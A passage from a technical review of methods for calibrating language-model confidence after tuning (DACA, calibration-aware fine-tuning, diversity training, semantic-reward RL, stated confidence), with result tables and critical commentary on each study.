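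On MMLU, DACA reduced the ECE of four chat models from 0.129–0.237 to 0.078–0.095, and it did better than temperature scaling with labels on three of them. This may be because Luo and colleagues fitted a separate temperature for each of the 57 subjects, with few questions per subject, and the base model's full set of probabilities probably gives more information per question than the correct letter alone.

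They also applied DACA to the released stages of Tulu 3 8B, using medical exam questions from MedMCQA:

| Stage | ECE before | ECE after | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.149 | 0.046 | 0.237 | 0.213 |
| SFT and DPO | 0.251 | 0.054 | 0.282 | 0.212 |
| SFT, DPO and RLVR | 0.252 | 0.060 | 0.282 | 0.212 |

DPO made calibration much worse, as the third view predicts, and RLVR added almost no further error. But temperature scaling with a single temperature removed most of the calibration error at every stage, much as it did for Kadavath and colleagues' RLHF models in 2022.

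Luo and colleagues do not measure ranking directly, but the Brier scores, which partly depend on it, give a hint. After scaling, calibration error is small at all three stages and the Brier scores are nearly identical. If DPO had badly damaged the ranking, the later scores should be worse, unless higher accuracy made up for it. This favours the second view, at least for the step from SFT to DPO. The comparison leaves out the base model's Brier score, so it would not reveal any damage from SFT.

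DACA can also work with an unrelated base model. With Gemma 3 12B as the base, for example, it reduced GPT-4o's ECE on MedMCQA from 0.212 to 0.070. For free-text answers, Luo and colleagues asked each model whether its own answer was correct and rescaled the probability of "Yes". The ECE of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on TruthfulQA fell from 0.310 to 0.052. With only two options, a single temperature cannot change the order of the scores, so the AUROC must have stayed the same.

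Luo and colleagues also report that DACA helps a model decide when to abstain, citing higher accuracy among answers above each confidence threshold from 0.55 to 0.95. That increase is expected when fewer answers reach the threshold, and a user could get a similar result by keeping the original scores and choosing a stricter threshold. DACA restores calibration, which makes thresholds easier to choose, but it is not designed to better separate correct answers from incorrect ones. Someone who runs both checkpoints on every question could also treat disagreement between them as a warning of error, which would change how answers are ranked.

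### Fine-tuning on labelled answers

Xiao and colleagues blame overconfidence on "preference collapse". Preference tuning pushes nearly all the probability onto the preferred response in each pair, even when human opinion is divided, and they argue that this carries over to the options in a multiple-choice question.

Their remedy, calibration-aware fine-tuning, is more SFT. They trained each finished chat model on 3,000 labelled questions from MMLU, MedMCQA and OpenBookQA (elementary science), computing the loss only on the answer letter. They then measured ECE on 2,000 other questions from the same datasets and 2,000 from ARC-Challenge, which was not in the training data:

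| Chat model | Same datasets: before | Temperature scaling | Fine-tuning | ARC: before | Temperature scaling | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.069 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.085 | 0.022 | 0.033 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.133 | 0.116 | 0.023 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.132 | 0.099 | 0.042 |

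On familiar datasets, temperature scaling removed between 42% and 60% of the calibration error, and fine-tuning removed more for every model. On ARC, fine-tuning was clearly better for OLMo 2 and Mistral, but temperature scaling worked just as well for Tulu 3 and slightly better for Vicuna. Fine-tuning did not make the models noticeably worse at chatting. When GPT-4 compared their responses with those of the original models, it preferred the fine-tuned model 46% to 62% of the time.

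SFT on answer letters corrects a chat model's overconfidence, although He and colleagues found that the same kind of training made a base model overconfident. The starting points differ. An overconfident chat model often gives the right letter very little probability, which makes the cross-entropy loss high. Raising that probability from 0.01 to 0.1 lowers the loss from 4.6 to 2.3. The questions here also come from several broad exams, while He and colleagues used a single narrow task.

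According to Xiao and colleagues, fine-tuning greatly reduces confidence in wrong answers and slightly increases it in right ones. If so, AUROC should have risen, as it did when Xie and colleagues applied SFT with labels to Qwen3-4B. But Xiao and colleagues report only ECE and accuracy, so the method clearly improves calibration, but its effect on discrimination is unmeasured. They include the base model only in a plot of ECE by training stage for Tulu 3.

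A second version of the method also trains on the text of the questions. To limit overconfidence, it sorts the training questions into bins by confidence, calculates the accuracy in each bin, and trains the top answer's probability towards that accuracy. This version raised Tulu 3's accuracy on the familiar datasets from 62.3% to 83.4%, with an ECE of 0.090. Accuracy on ARC rose by less than two points, so most of the gain seems specific to the training datasets.

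Xiao and colleagues explain the higher ECE with a theory in which models above a certain accuracy cannot be perfectly calibrated. This may limit what fine-tuning can achieve, but anyone with labelled examples can still recalibrate the confidence shown to users by replacing each score with the accuracy of its bin. This doesn't change the model's answers.

### Training for varied answers

Rescaling cannot help when the score depends on differences between samples and a chat model gives the same wrong answer every time. Li, Dai and Li (2026) found in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* that Llama 3 8B Instruct gave the same answer, word for word, in all ten samples for about 12% of its errors on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles.

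One attempted repair was to train chat models to vary their wording. In the SFT version, a language model rewrote each correct answer several times, and a separate check discarded any set of answers that did not all mean the same thing. The chat model was then trained on every remaining rewording. In the DPO version, the preferred response was a list of differently worded correct answers, and the rejected response was a list of nearly identical answers.

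To test a model, Li and colleagues graded one answer generated at a temperature of 0.05 and measured semantic entropy over nine more at 0.8. These AUROCs are averages over TriviaQA, SQuAD and Natural Questions:

| Chat model | Before | Ordinary SFT | Varied SFT | Varied DPO | Varied SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.703 | 0.719 | 0.726 | 0.711 | 0.739 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.720 | 0.747 | 0.756 | 0.774 | 0.770 |
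| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.713 | 0.743 | 0.764 | 0.753 | 0.775 |

The combined method raised AUROC by 0.049 on average, but ordinary SFT produced about half that gain without varied answers. Both methods also lowered accuracy on TriviaQA, the combined method by 5 to 8 percentage points. If the new errors are easy to detect, they can raise AUROC even when detection of the original errors doesn't improve.

Varied DPO is better evidence because it raised AUROC by 0.034 on average while leaving accuracy almost unchanged or slightly higher. Individual results are noisy, though. The published accuracies are all consistent with multiples of 0.25%, which suggests about 400 questions per dataset. At that size, a single AUROC has a standard error of about 0.03.

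Training on different wordings of correct answers helps detect wrong ones. One explanation is that a model that knows a fact can probably begin its answer in several ways and still reach it, while a model that doesn't may well give a different answer when the opening changes. This fits the results for SFT. At a threshold that accepted 80% of the correct answers, the share of errors that semantic entropy missed on Natural Questions fell from 33.7% to 19.0%.

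Li and colleagues also report that a fine-tuned model's entropy helps predict errors in the original model's answers. This suggests that the gains do not come only from changing which questions the model gets wrong. Their DPO training increases variety by preferring varied responses, which complicates the idea that DPO itself destroys variety.

The method therefore improves discrimination over the untreated chat model, but Li and colleagues did not test calibration or include a base model. Their results also provide little evidence about token probabilities, because the score uses only the groups of sampled answers.

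### Rewarding agreement only when it is correct

Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, change the reward in reinforcement learning instead. Ordinary RLVR gives every wrong answer a reward of zero, whether or not the model repeats it. Their method, Calibration with Semantic Reward (CSR), draws eight answers to each training question and gives answer $j$ the reward

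$$r_j=Q_j+\lambda\big[Q_j\hat p_j+(1-Q_j)(1-\hat p_j)\big]$$

Here $Q_j$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and $\hat p_j$ is the share of the other seven answers that agree with it. A right answer scores higher when more of the others agree with it, and a wrong answer scores higher when fewer do.

Suppose five of the eight answers are right and the other three give the same wrong answer. With $\lambda=1$, each right answer earns $1+4/7=1.57$ and each wrong one earns $1-2/7=0.71$. If the three wrong answers all differed, each would earn 1. Training therefore makes right answers more consistent and wrong answers more varied.

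On hard questions, the reward can favor wrong answers over right ones. Yu and colleagues gradually increase $\lambda$ from 0.8 to 1.2. At 1.2, if only one of eight sampled answers is right, that answer earns 1, while a wrong answer that no other sample repeats earns 1.2. This may be one reason Llama 3.1 8B was less accurate with CSR than with RLVR alone (27.0% versus 30.8%) on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. When the researchers removed the correctness reward, accuracy fell to about 3%.

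They trained three chat models on 10,000 labelled HotpotQA questions and converted the semantic entropy of 16 samples into a confidence score. The results below are averages over HotpotQA and three datasets that were not used in training. What Yu and colleagues call the "base" model is the untreated chat model:

| Chat model | ECE, untreated | ECE, RLVR | ECE, CSR | AUROC, untreated | AUROC, RLVR | AUROC, CSR |
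|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.173 | 0.186 | 0.108 | 0.747 | 0.767 | 0.834 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.259 | 0.258 | 0.111 | 0.788 | 0.782 | 0.868 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 | 0.206 | 0.130 | 0.743 | 0.748 | 0.805 |

CSR improved both calibration and discrimination, whereas RLVR barely changed either. Both methods used reinforcement learning on the same questions, so this difference strongly supports the third view's claim that the objective matters. RLVR's small effect also suggests that a plain correctness reward does little further harm to discrimination in an already tuned model.

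The size of the AUROC gains depends partly on the grading. A question counts as correct if at least half of its 16 samples are right. If the samples vary so much that no answer reaches half, the question always counts as wrong, and its entropy is also high. This probably favours methods that make samples more varied. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by grading a separate answer.

Yu and colleagues also tried a different confidence score, training a random forest, a standard statistical classifier, to predict correctness from the similarity between samples. With this score, retraining the language model with CSR improved ranking but not calibration. AUROC rose from 0.750 for the untreated Llama model to 0.792 after CSR, while ECE got slightly worse, going from 0.029 to 0.031. Good calibration therefore did not require retraining the language model.

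It is doubtful that CSR recovers something that tuning had destroyed. In Aichberger and colleagues' comparison, tuning lowered the AUROC of sampled groups for Llama 3.1 8B by 0.025 on short phrases. CSR's average gain for that model is 0.087, more than three times that loss. The datasets and grading differ, but at least part of the gain probably comes from the new labels. The gain was also much larger on HotpotQA (0.208) than on the three datasets without training questions (0.031 to 0.055).

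### Asking for a stated confidence

Another option is to ignore the probabilities and ask the model to state its confidence. Tian and colleagues showed in 2023 that careful prompts could produce better-calibrated confidence. But when Luo and colleagues tested four newer chat models on MMLU, stated confidence had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than the raw probabilities for only one, Llama 3 70B.

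Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, tested how closely stated confidence agrees with internal confidence in 30 Llama, Mistral and Qwen models. On eight classification tasks, each model gave an answer and a confidence score from 0 to 10, which the researchers compared with the probability of that answer among the permitted options. The average correlation across individual questions was 0.135, so one measure accounts for less than 2% of the variation in the other.

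The two measures correlate more strongly when averaged over whole tasks (0.48), largely because tuned models have higher values on both than base models. Among the tuned models alone, the correlation was about zero. Error detection requires the measures to agree on individual questions, because a user has to decide which answers to check.

Zhang and colleagues also compared tuned models with their base versions. The correlation between stated and internal confidence was slightly higher in the tuned models (0.172 against 0.118), but not significantly so. The ECE of their stated confidence was clearly higher (0.287 against 0.191). Tuning therefore seems to worsen the calibration of stated confidence too, although the prompts also differed, since the base models saw two worked examples and the tuned models had instructions instead.

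Many answers again get the same score, which is part of the trouble. Smaller base models, for example, often output an 8 or a 10. Examples in the prompt with different but neighbouring scores helped preserve some of the order. Adding criticism or approval to the prompt raised the stated confidence without bringing it closer to the probabilities.

Zhang and colleagues compared the two measures with each other but did not report how well either ranks right answers above wrong ones, so weak agreement doesn't prove that stated confidence is the worse error detector. On one task, involving humorous changes to names, the two measures agreed fairly well even though accuracy was low. Bentegeac and colleagues provide more direct evidence from medical exams, where token probabilities had a higher AUROC than stated confidence in all seven chat models.

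Developers can also train a model to state its confidence more accurately. Yu and colleagues tested two such methods. Rewarding Doubt scores the stated confidence with a logarithmic rule, and RLCR adds a Brier-score term to the usual reward for correct answers. RLCR reduced average ECE in all three chat models, but its AUROCs (0.675 to 0.703) were lower than those of semantic entropy in the untreated models (0.743 to 0.788). Rewarding Doubt raised AUROC in Llama and Mistral but lowered it in Qwen.

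These comparisons are imperfect because the researchers graded a single answer for the stated-confidence methods and 16 samples for semantic entropy. Rewarding Doubt also led Mistral to decline 34.5% of the HotpotQA questions, and the researchers counted each refusal as wrong. If the model gave its refusals low confidence, counting them this way would have raised AUROC without making false answers easier to find.
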